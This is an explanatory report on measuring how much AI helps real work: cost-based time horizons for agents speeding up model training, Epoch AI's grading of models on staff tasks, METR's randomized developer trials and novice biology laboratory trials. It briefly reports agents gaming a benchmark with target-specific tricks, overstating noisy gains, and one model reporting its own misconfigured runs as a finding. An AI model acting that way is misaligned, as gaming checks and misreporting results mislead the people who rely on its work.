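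To estimate *c*, METR interviewed two leading contestants about six of their records. The six records took 142 hours in total and made training 9.8% faster, or about 14 hours per 1%. An AI judge that read all the contributions estimated 10 hours per 1%, which METR raised to 16 because the judge had underestimated the hours on the six records. At $150 an hour, this comes to $2,400 per 1%, which METR rounded to $2,500.

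Six models then spent up to $10,000 each over five days, starting from the record of March 2026. The agents reported steady progress, but part of it was random variation in training time from run to run. If this variation has a standard deviation of 0.3% and an agent tries 100 changes that make no difference, the luckiest one will still look about 0.75% faster. GPT-5.5 tried around 650 variants. When METR repeated the promising runs at least 40 times each, the gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared entirely, so their horizon was zero. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300.

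The two best models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made training about 1.5% and 1% faster. The contest's maintainer said he would merge roughly 70% of their ideas. He liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, but described much of the rest as "fiddling with knobs". He rejected tricks that worked only for the contest's exact target, such as freezing part of the model just before it reached that target. The ideas he would merge produced about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. So Opus 4.8's usable improvement was about 0.9%, which people could have made for about $2,250.

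The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work.

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If people are two and a half times as efficient as METR assumed, the horizon of Opus 4.8 falls by a factor of 27. But METR's estimate of human effort is more likely to be too low than too high, which would make the true horizons longer. For example, one contestant spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about the contest in general. Spread over his 18 records, that adds 28 hours to each, more than the 24-hour average for the records in the interviews.

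The agents' cost figures are also incomplete, because METR counted model fees and computing but not the time its staff spent repeating runs or the maintainer spent judging the ideas. METR also thinks its setup wasted money, because experiments made up 70% to 90% of most agents' costs. Cheaper experiments probably wouldn't change the horizons much, since the agents had mostly run out of ideas.

At its horizon, an agent has achieved exactly what people would have achieved for the same money, so an agent with a $3,300 horizon saves nothing by spending the full $3,300. For example, an agent might make a program 1% faster for $500 but need $3,000 in total to reach 1.2%. Its horizon is $3,000, but it makes sense to stop at $500, which saves $2,000 compared with paying people for the same 1%. METR calls this smaller number the cost saving. It is closer to the agent's economic value, but harder to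 estimate. Neither number covers people and agents working together, which is how most developers use AI.

These runs don't include the models released in the second half of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a simulation on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, the model scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Like the 90-fold speedup on GDPval, these times don't include human work. An agent that works faster and fails less often should have a longer horizon, but how much longer depends on whether it also has better ideas.

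### Equal on an index, 17 points apart at work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, graded models on its own staff's work and first published results in October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to planning research. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would have. It got one attempt at each task, without human help. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, each meeting 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work.

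In November, Epoch tested six models again, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. These two roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. But when Hong (2026) graded their work by hand in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Neither met the standard for employees on any task.

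A tie on an index can hide large differences, because strengths in one field make up for weaknesses in another. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows this for the previous pair of models. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Fable 5.1 scored 164. GPT-6 Astra's lead came partly from a record score of 170 in mathematics, but it trailed in software engineering, 164 to 167. Proving theorems is not the main work of Epoch's staff, so a lead in mathematics is worth little to them.

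Most benchmarks also consist of tasks that are easy to grade, whereas much of Epoch's work requires judgment. In the November research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example from October. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but gave them too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a finding about the models' abilities. A model can't make that mistake on a benchmark with fixed questions and answers.

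Chance could account for part of the 17 points. With 11 equally weighted tasks, raising one from complete failure to full marks adds 9 points to the average. The result also depends on the field of work. In the same month, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, though they found it bad at software engineering. They criticise GDPval for choosing occupations by their share of the economy, and prefer fields where the best models are worth their price. A company in one of those fields might reasonably ignore Epoch's ranking.

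An Epoch score of 65% means that an output met 65% of the requirements, not that 65% of outputs were acceptable. Hong and colleagues stress that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of the outputs if an employee had submitted it. The score also doesn't measure how long the revision would take. Anyone can see that a chart is too cluttered, but someone has to go through an experiment to discover that a fifth of its runs failed because of a wrong setting. The models might not be much help with this checking, since in November they preferred their own output to better work by people.

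Grading models against the full quality of an employee's work can also make them look less useful than they are. In November, two Claude models analysed a data centre about as well as a contractor would, work Epoch might otherwise have to pay for. Epoch had also removed a simple chart-making task from the October set because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch removes tasks as soon as models can do them, the average score will understate how much of its work AI can take over.

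The Remote Labor Index measures the share of real freelance projects, such as animations and architectural designs, that an AI completes to a professional standard, with no partial credit. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports that the best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. Fable 5 earned the July score, ahead of Opus 4.8 (8.3%) and GPT-5.5 (6.3%). According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, each agent could work on a project for up to 24 hours, during which a second agent criticised the result as a demanding client would and the first agent then revised it.

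The 16.1% figure is an acceptance rate rather than a rubric score, so the break-even formula applies directly. If failed projects are worthless, handing a project to the AI saves time only when specifying and reviewing it take less than 16.1% of the time needed to do the project by hand, or about 97 minutes for a ten-hour project.

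## Randomized trials in software and AI research

Regraded benchmarks give separate figures for the parts of a net gain, which are how often a model succeeds, how long a person needs to judge its work, and how long the task takes by hand. A randomized trial times people as they do the task with the AI, check and fix the result, and hand in finished work, so the measured time already combines these parts. METR has run three such trials in software and AI research, and in the third, everyone worked with AI.

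### Slower with the AI tools of early 2025

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, timed 16 developers on 246 tasks between February and June 2025. The developers worked on open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. These projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and were about ten years old. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

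Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Developers could use any AI tool, or none, on 136 tasks, and had to do the other 110 without generative AI. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They submitted each finished change to the project for its usual review, made the corrections the reviewer asked for, and reported how long they had worked before and after the review.

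Earlier trials mostly found that AI helped, but Becker and colleagues point out that those trials used less realistic tasks or measures. Peng and colleagues, for example, found a 56% speedup when programmers wrote a very basic web server that had to pass a few automatic tests. Such servers are probably common in a model's training data. Other trials counted pull requests, which can increase because people split their work into smaller pieces. In METR's trial, the developers defined each task before they knew whether they could use AI for it, so they couldn't split it up afterwards.

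To estimate the effect of AI, Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + error

where *T* is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and *F* is the developer's prediction of the time without AI. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1. This came to +19%, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%. The average AI task actually took 34% longer than the average task without AI, but part of that was bad luck in the coin flips. The developers had expected the AI tasks to take 116 minutes by hand and the others only 106, and including *F* in the equation corrects for this.

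### What the developers believed

The developers, and the experts whom Becker and colleagues asked to predict the result, all expected AI to save time.

| Source of the figure | Minutes with AI for a task that takes 100 minutes by hand |
|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | 61 |
| Machine learning experts' prediction | 62 |
| Developers' prediction before the tasks | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 |
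| Measured result | 119 |

The developers barely changed their minds after weeks of using the tools, though they judged other aspects of their work fairly well. Their predictions of how long tasks would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. They also had some idea of where AI would help, since it didn't slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time. But they misjudged its average effect. A developer who finishes a task with AI never finds out how long the same task would have taken without it.

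This makes it risky to rely on people's own estimates of the time they save. If Becker and colleagues had only surveyed the developers, they would have reported a time saving of a fifth. But we can't correct other surveys by subtracting the same error, because the error may differ for other people and tools.

The developers may also have valued something other than speed. After the trial, 69% of them kept using Cursor. Some said working with AI took less effort, though one noticed no difference. METR paid the developers by the hour, so they had no financial reason to prefer the faster method.

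### Where the time went

Becker and colleagues labelled what the developers were doing in screen recordings, at intervals of about ten seconds. Their analysis covers 74 tasks and 84 hours of video. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. The share of time with no activity on the screen also rose somewhat. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took about 9% of their time, and waiting for it took about 4%.

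If a task takes 100 minutes by hand and 119 with AI, about 11 of the 119 minutes (9%) go to review and cleanup and 5 go to waiting. Without those 16 minutes, the task would still take 103 minutes, so faster review alone would not have made working with AI faster than working by hand. The 9% probably leaves out some checking and repair, because testing and debugging had a separate label and some of the code that the developers tested and debugged came from the AI.

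The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes Cursor suggested. Three quarters said they read every line of AI-generated code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw everything away and solved it by hand. In the formula for expected time, this outcome takes the longest, because the developer spends time on the attempt, the review and the whole task.

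Some of this repair work was avoidable. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant who works on the code of the forum LessWrong describes repeatedly correcting the same small violations of the project's conventions. Instructions written once and stored for the model would have prevented many of them, but the developer hadn't bothered to write any. The developer was also struck by how much more capable the models had become since February.

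### Which explanations fit the evidence

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have used it when working by hand would have been faster.
- They knew their projects very well. AI slowed them down more on familiar kinds of tasks and on tasks for which they didn't need to look anything up.
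- The projects were large and complex. Developers reported that the AI sometimes made strange changes in unrelated parts of the code.
- The AI's output was unreliable, as the low acceptance rate shows.
- Much of what the developers knew wasn't written down anywhere. For example, a model may delete an odd-looking line because it doesn't know that users with old data still need it.

Most of these reasons are less likely to apply to a programmer who starts a small project or joins an unfamiliar one. One developer who had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain points in a developer's work) thought AI had saved three hours on a single task.

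Becker and colleagues also found evidence against six explanations for the slowdown, most of which would have made it an artefact of the trial. Unfamiliarity with Cursor is an unlikely cause, because developers who used similar editors with and without AI still took 24% longer with it. Inaccurate reporting of hours is also unlikely, because the lengths of the screen recordings gave almost the same result. Some unfinished tasks had no recorded time for corrections after review, but the slowdown was still 14% to 23% under extreme assumptions about the missing time. The developers mostly used the best models available at the time, so the models weren't out of date.

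For the other ten explanations, the evidence was mixed or missing. One of these was lack of practice with Cursor. Up to 50 hours of experience made no clear difference, but the only developer with more than 50 hours seemed to be about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. With this developer's tasks included, the speedup for developers with more than 50 hours fell to roughly zero. Becker and colleagues warn against reading too much into any of these subgroups.

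Even the main result might not hold for another group of developers. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, a reanalysis on LessWrong, assumes that the effect of AI varies as much between trials as effects do in medicine and economics. Under that assumption, repeat trials could plausibly find anything from 55% less time to 193% more, and the probability of a slowdown was only 66% to 79%. The width of this range comes from the assumption, not from a measurement of how much developers differ, which the trial couldn't measure very well with 16 volunteers.

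### When people refuse to work without AI

METR's second trial began in August 2025, by which time many developers had started using coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It included 57 developers, more than 800 tasks and 143 projects. Ten developers had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, some smaller and newer.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
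|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Negative numbers mean tasks took less time with AI. Both intervals for the second trial include zero, so the results don't rule out a small slowdown. METR also has several reasons for not taking the results at face value.

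First, some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. One who had been in the first trial wanted to help but was torn because they liked using AI so much. The first trial may have had the same problem on a smaller scale. No one raised it during recruitment, but one developer said afterwards that they would be unlikely to do such a trial again.

Many of those who did take part held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 by hand, because it would be painful if the coin flip ruled out AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 100 minutes by hand. AI saves 5% on six of them and 60% on the other four, which is 27% overall. If the developer submits only the first six, the estimated saving will be 5%. Adding more tasks like those six would make the estimate more precise but no closer to 27%. The coin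 flip makes the comparison fair for the tasks in the trial, but it can't correct for the ones that developers withheld beforehand.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It believes higher expectations of AI were the main reason for the refusals, but the lower pay probably contributed. This makes it harder to tell how much of the difference between the two trials comes from better AI.

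Another problem was that, after the coin flip, some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Suppose a developer has two tasks without AI, which would take one hour and five hours, and two similar ones with AI, which take half as long. If the developer gives up on the five-hour task, the average is one hour without AI and an hour and a half with it, so AI appears to slow the work down. Adjusting for predicted times helps if the developer knew in advance which task was long, but not if people abandon tasks that turn out to be harder than they expected.

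Finally, coding agents made it unclear what time the developers should record. Suppose someone instructs an agent for 10 minutes, works on something else for 40 minutes while it runs, and then reviews the result for 15. By hand, the task would have taken 50 minutes. Counting only the time the person spent on it, the task took 25 minutes with AI, half as long as by hand. Counting all the time from start to finish, it took 65 minutes, 30% longer than by hand. Running several agents at once makes it even harder to divide the hours among tasks, because the effort of switching between them doesn't belong to any single task.

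The refusals and withheld tasks make AI look less helpful than it was, and the unfinished tasks probably do too. Errors in recording time could bias the estimate in either direction. Some developers also told METR that the quality of their work differed with AI, for example because they wrote more or fewer tests. METR believes AI probably sped up developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

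*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) uses the published data to examine whether the missing developers and tasks could hide a large speedup. The overall speedup was 6%. It was 12% on tasks where the developers had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the rest, and the developer who gained the most had an estimated speedup of 25%. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled those at the top of this range, which gave a speedup of about 20%.

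TFD deliberately uses assumptions that favour AI and doesn't present the 20% as a best guess. The 20% isn't an upper limit either, because the calculation can only use gains that appear in the data. A task that takes 2 hours instead of 20 saves 90%, and if developers withheld many tasks like that, the true saving could be much larger. The gain in value could still be modest, because people may do such a task only when AI makes it quick.

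### Comparing one model with the next

METR listed several alternatives, including shorter trials with higher pay and a return to assigned tasks. *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on LessWrong, proposes estimating how long a fixed set of tasks would take a person without AI, then having engineers do the tasks with each new model. Fifty tasks of about an hour each would cost roughly $10,000 per model. Nobody has to work without AI, but any error in the estimates carries over to the speedup. The post's example is a basic JavaScript interpreter, which it estimates would take 80 hours without AI. If an engineer builds one in two hours with an agent, the speedup is 40-fold, but only 20-fold if the true figure is 40 hours.

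METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud, does not use such an estimate. It randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active human time for the same task, speeding up a script for fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts an existing model to a purpose. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the other group reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8x.

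This design avoids several problems of the second trial. Participants couldn't withhold tasks, and they had little reason to refuse to take part, since everyone got a capable model. Any time they spent checking and repairing the AI's work came out of their eight hours, so the 1.8x figure already accounts for that time.

But the trial compares two models, so it doesn't measure how much either one helps compared with no AI. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast at this task as they are without AI, Fable 5 might make them about 2.7 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 slowed them down by a fifth, Fable 5 would make them about 1.4 times as fast. Researchers could link a series of such trials, each comparing a new model with the one before, but they would still learn only the speedup over the oldest model. Errors would also compound. Three steps measured at 1.8x multiply to 5.8x, but if the true value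 of each step is 1.5x, the total is only 3.4x.

A speedup in reaching a fixed result can also overstate or understate the difference in final results, so it helps to know both. As an invented example, suppose the script takes 100 minutes to run at first. People using the older model cut that to 50 minutes after eight hours of work. People using the newer model reach 50 minutes after 4.4 hours, but then run out of ideas and finish with a script that takes 48 minutes. The speedup is 1.8x, but their final script is only two minutes faster. If they had instead cut the run time to 20 minutes, a level the older model's users might never reach, 1.8x would understate the difference.

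Counting only active human time leaves out the hours when an agent works alone. Someone with the newer model might spend 4.4 hours giving instructions and reading results, and leave the agent running for another ten. Someone with the older model might work actively for eight hours and leave it running for two. The first person does less work but gets the result after 14.4 hours instead of 10. Active time also excludes the price of the model and of the chips it uses to run experiments. Measuring only active time may be right if researchers' attention is scarce, but an agent that saves one researcher's time by running many more experiments may use up the chips that a colleague needs.

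The task also suits AI unusually well because a program can immediately measure whether a script has become faster, while much of research has no such score. And people may not use a better model to finish more of their own work. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) argues that trials with assigned tasks can't show whether developers get more done in their actual jobs, and its title reports the opposite of the pilot's result for models with higher benchmark scores. The pilot's result is better evidence about what a newer model makes possible on one kind of problem than about how much a research team will produce with it.

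### Can other people maintain the code?

In all three trials, timing ended when the participant finished. But other developers may have to change the code for years, and AI could make this harder, for example by producing more code than necessary. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a web application, with or without an AI assistant. In the second, new participants each received one of these solutions at random and developed it further without AI.

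Developers who received AI-assisted code were not significantly faster or slower than the others. The quality of their own code didn't differ significantly either, as measured by an automatic score that penalises features known to make code hard to understand. When the first developer had been a regular user of AI, the code may even have become slightly better. In the first phase, the median time was 30.7% lower with AI, but Borg and colleagues treat that comparison as observational, so the people who used AI may have differed from those who didn't.

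This is reassuring, but even small increases in maintenance time can add up. Suppose a feature takes three hours by hand and AI saves 30.7% of that, or 55 minutes. If other developers later make five changes to the feature, each normally taking three hours, a slowdown of about 6% on those changes would cancel the saving. An experiment in which people of very different skill each make one change could easily miss a 6% difference.

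The trial also took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common. Developers used assistants that completed lines or answered questions, so they probably understood most of the code they submitted. With an agent, one person can submit thousands of lines without reading them. But developers today would also usually have AI to help them change the code, which could make a confusing program less of a problem. These differences could change the result in either direction, so it can't be assumed to apply to code written by the agents of 2026.

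Borg and colleagues warn of "cognitive debt", which builds up when developers leave so much of the thinking to AI that they no longer understand their own programs. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a study of current coding agents, suggests that this is a real problem, reporting that agents improved productivity but harmed understanding. The loss would matter most to people like those in METR's first trial, whose detailed knowledge of their projects was one reason they were so fast without AI. If they relied on agents for several years, they might lose some of that knowledge. AI would then seem to help more, partly because they had become slower without it. Becker and colleagues raise the same possibility for programming skills in general.

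### Which costs the clock includes

METR's first two trials randomized whether developers could use AI on each task. This design includes more of the costs of checking, fixing and integrating AI's work than most benchmarks do, but not all of them.

| Cost | Does the measured time include it? |
|---|---|
| Writing prompts and supplying context | Yes |
| Waiting for the AI | Yes, if the developer does nothing else meanwhile |
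| The developer's own checking and repairs | Yes, including corrections after review |
| A colleague's review | No |
| Subscriptions and computing | No |
| Learning to use the tool before the trial | No |
| Faults that someone finds after the task is finished | No |
| Code that is harder to change later | No, or it counts against the wrong group |

The corrections after review took 15 minutes on average with AI and 9 without it. This difference could easily be due to chance, but six minutes is 5% of a two-hour task, so a trial that stopped timing when the developer first submitted the code could miss a noticeable part of the time spent fixing AI's work. The measured time also excludes the reviewer's work. If a reviewer needs ten minutes longer for AI-assisted code, the project loses ten minutes that aren't counted. The projects in the first trial had strict reviews, so few faults probably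 got through. Where reviewers are less careful, more of the fixing will happen after timing has stopped.

Costs that carry over from one task to another are harder to assign, because each developer does some tasks with AI and some without. For example, a developer might use AI to write a function on Monday and have to change it without AI on Thursday. If Monday's code is so confusing that Thursday's task takes 20 minutes longer, those 20 minutes count as time spent without AI, which makes AI look better. Carryover can also make AI look worse, for example if tests that the AI wrote on Monday help the developer find a mistake on Thursday.

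Researchers could avoid much of this by assigning each developer to work either always with AI or always without it, and by following them for months. Assigning whole projects would be better still, because developers who share a project inherit each other's code. But METR expects even more people would refuse to join if they might have to give up AI completely. Such a trial would also need many more participants, because developers differ so much in speed. With sixteen developers, each group would have only eight, probably too few to detect even a 19% slowdown.

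## Trials of AI help in biology

A biologist may wait days to learn that an experiment has failed, and may still not know why. Bad advice from an AI can therefore waste much more time in a laboratory than at a computer.

By early 2025, AI models could answer written questions about failed experiments better than most experts. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But experts had written these questions and described each problem in the right technical terms. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, recognise a bad answer and carry out a good one by hand. In a post for METR, one of the researchers who then tested novices recalls that it was unclear whether they could do all this with a model's help.

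### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest such trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Earlier hands-on trials were short or had at most about ten participants. This one ran from June to August 2025 with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to have access to the internet but no AI, and 77 to have access to both the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions. All participants took a four-hour course in using language models before learning which group they were in.

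The participants worked alone for up to 39 sessions of four hours each. Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial, gave them a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each of five tasks, but no instructions. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The main outcome was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and virus production. These three tasks together model the creation of a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus in the trial was harmless. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each result came from.

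Four people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%, 95% confidence interval 2.0% to 12.6%), compared with five people in the internet group, who had no AI (6.6%, 2.8% to 14.5%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, but the interval for this ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by half.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
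|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | +4 (−9 to +17) |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | +14 (−2 to +28) |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | −3 (−15 to +9) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | +6 (−5 to +18) |
| Measuring the amount of RNA | 7% | 10% | +4 (−6 to +13) |
| All three core tasks | 7% | 5% | −1 (−10 to +7) |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but the interval for the difference between groups includes zero on every task. The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture, where people with AI succeeded about six days earlier on average and typically needed three attempts instead of four. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% of the AI group and 63% of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, a statistically significant difference. That comparison is somewhat weaker evidence because it leaves out people who dropped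 out after random assignment, although equal numbers remained in each group.

Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These 21 results are not independent, because anyone who finishes a task has also completed its earlier steps. A few stronger participants in one group could therefore put it ahead at nearly every step. A statistical model of each person's progress gave a probability of 81% to 96% that AI helped, depending on the task.

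Because so few people had succeeded, Hong and colleagues decided after the trial to fit a Bayesian model to all five tasks together. It estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. For a typical task of this kind, the estimate was 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62). The estimate for the core tasks is above 1, even though fewer people completed them with AI than without it, because the model also uses results from the other tasks and from people who completed only some of the core ones. The estimates are therefore reliable only if AI's effect on one task is informative about its effect on another.

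Biologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The upper end of the confidence interval for the difference between the groups is 7 percentage points, so the trial is evidence against the 15-point gain they expected. According to METR, several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat as a result.

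### Why the models didn't help more

The participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day. Yet both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows how to handle equipment better than text can. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI lost confidence that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

In the cloning task, the AI group submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but requested the correct materials at about the same rate, even though much of the task was planning, which should suit a language model. Timing only the first request would have shown a gain from AI that disappeared when the request also had to be correct.

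Rodriguez and colleagues used the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models to find where the cloning attempts failed. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis found that 56 of them requested the correct ones. But many had requested several alternatives and later used the wrong ones. Only 29 people made their last attempt with materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 succeeded.

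This makes a lack of manual skill a less convincing explanation for the failures. If 56 people had a workable plan, only 21% of them carried it out, compared with 41% if 29 people had one. If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the 41% rate, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That would be 32% of the AI group, against 18% of the internet group. This estimate is optimistic, because the people who arrived at a workable plan were probably more capable than the others.

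The participants may also have used the models poorly. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photo, even though a photo might have helped a model spot a problem. But Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, did better at cell culture. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models did much worse than the 2026 models when prompts were badly written. If so, newer models will help even people who haven't learned to use them well.

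### Which costs a laboratory trial includes

Everyone had a fixed amount of time, as in METR's comparison of two models, so hours lost to misunderstood advice, checking and failed attempts lower the novices' success rate. The core result is therefore close to a measure of net uplift.

The trial doesn't show how much each cost contributed. A person may fail because the advice was wrong, they misunderstood good advice, they spent too long checking it, or their technique was poor. Hong and colleagues recorded how long people used the models and various websites, but not how much of that time went to checking. The trial's fixed length also hides delays, because someone who would have succeeded the day after it ended counts as a failure, just like someone who never would have.

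The trial also excluded the work and expense of setting up a laboratory and buying materials. Participants did the core tasks separately, so a person who failed at cloning could still attempt virus production with supplied material. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that even the successful participants could have completed such a project on their own. AI might help more or less with the stages the trial left out than with those it included.

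A determined attacker also wouldn't be bound by some of the trial's rules. Participants couldn't email an expert, post a question in a forum or study the tasks at home. These rules applied to both groups, so they don't make the comparison unfair, but AI might matter less to someone who can ask an expert, and more to someone who can spend every evening using it.

### When help with single steps disappears at the end

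A modest improvement at each step of a project can more than double the chance of completing it. If a novice has a 60% chance of completing each of six independent steps, the chance of completing all six is 0.6⁶ = 4.7%. If AI raises the chance for each step to 70%, the chance of completing all six rises to 0.7⁶ = 11.8%, about two and a half times as high.

If the project had a seventh step that only 20% of novices could complete, and AI didn't help with that step, AI would raise the chance of completing the project from 0.9% to 2.4%. Success would still be two and a half times as likely with AI, but the absolute gain would shrink from 7.1 percentage points to 1.4. A trial with 76 people in each group would have, on average, about one success without AI and two with it.

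Cloning played a similar role in Active Site's trial. Fourteen people with AI succeeded at virus production, compared with nine without it. But only four of the fourteen had also succeeded at cloning, compared with five of the nine, so the AI group was behind on the core outcome. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that one or two lucky participants can change such a result.

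In practice, the steps are rarely independent. Multiplying the internet group's success rates on the three core tasks gives 1.2%, but 6.6% of the group completed all three. One reason is that participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. Another is probably that people who are good at one task tend to be good at the others. So AI can help many people complete one more step without changing how many complete them all.

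How large would a trial have to be? A standard formula for the number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates without and with AI. The number 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real (80% power). For a rise from 5% to 10%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025 = 431 people per group, more than five times as many as Active Site had. Hong and colleagues tested only for a benefit, not for harm, which lowers the number needed per group to about 340.

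| Effect of AI | Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better at one step | 60% | 70% | 353 |
| Better at all six steps | 4.7% | 11.8% | 231 |
| The same, plus one hard step without help | 0.9% | 2.4% | about 1,250 |

If AI helps with every step, the gains compound, and a trial that measures only the final outcome needs fewer people to detect an effect than one that measures a single step. But one hard step that AI doesn't help with increases the number of people needed more than fivefold. This is a good reason to record both how far people get and whether they finish.

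Active Site chose its sample size assuming that 19% of people would succeed without AI and 40% with it. Because so few succeeded, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (from 6.6% to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (to about 17%). The lack of a significant difference is therefore much stronger evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one.

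The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. According to METR, most of the costs were fixed, so a trial with twice as many participants should cost less than twice as much.

### Larger gains at a computer

Novices gain much more from AI when they only have to answer questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by the AI company Scale AI and SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics. The trial had 57 participants and eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for the longest. The researchers randomly assigned the 47 participants with a technical background to work with or without AI, and the other ten alternated between the two. The AI users could consult several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

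AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%, a factor of about 3.4. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is the ratio of the odds, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Odds compare right answers with wrong ones, so 5% accuracy means odds of 1 to 19.

On the virology test where o3 had done well, the novices' score rose from 5.1% to 27.7%, above the 22.2% that experts achieved without AI. The novices also beat the experts on two of the three other tests that allowed a comparison. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so unequal time may explain some of the difference.

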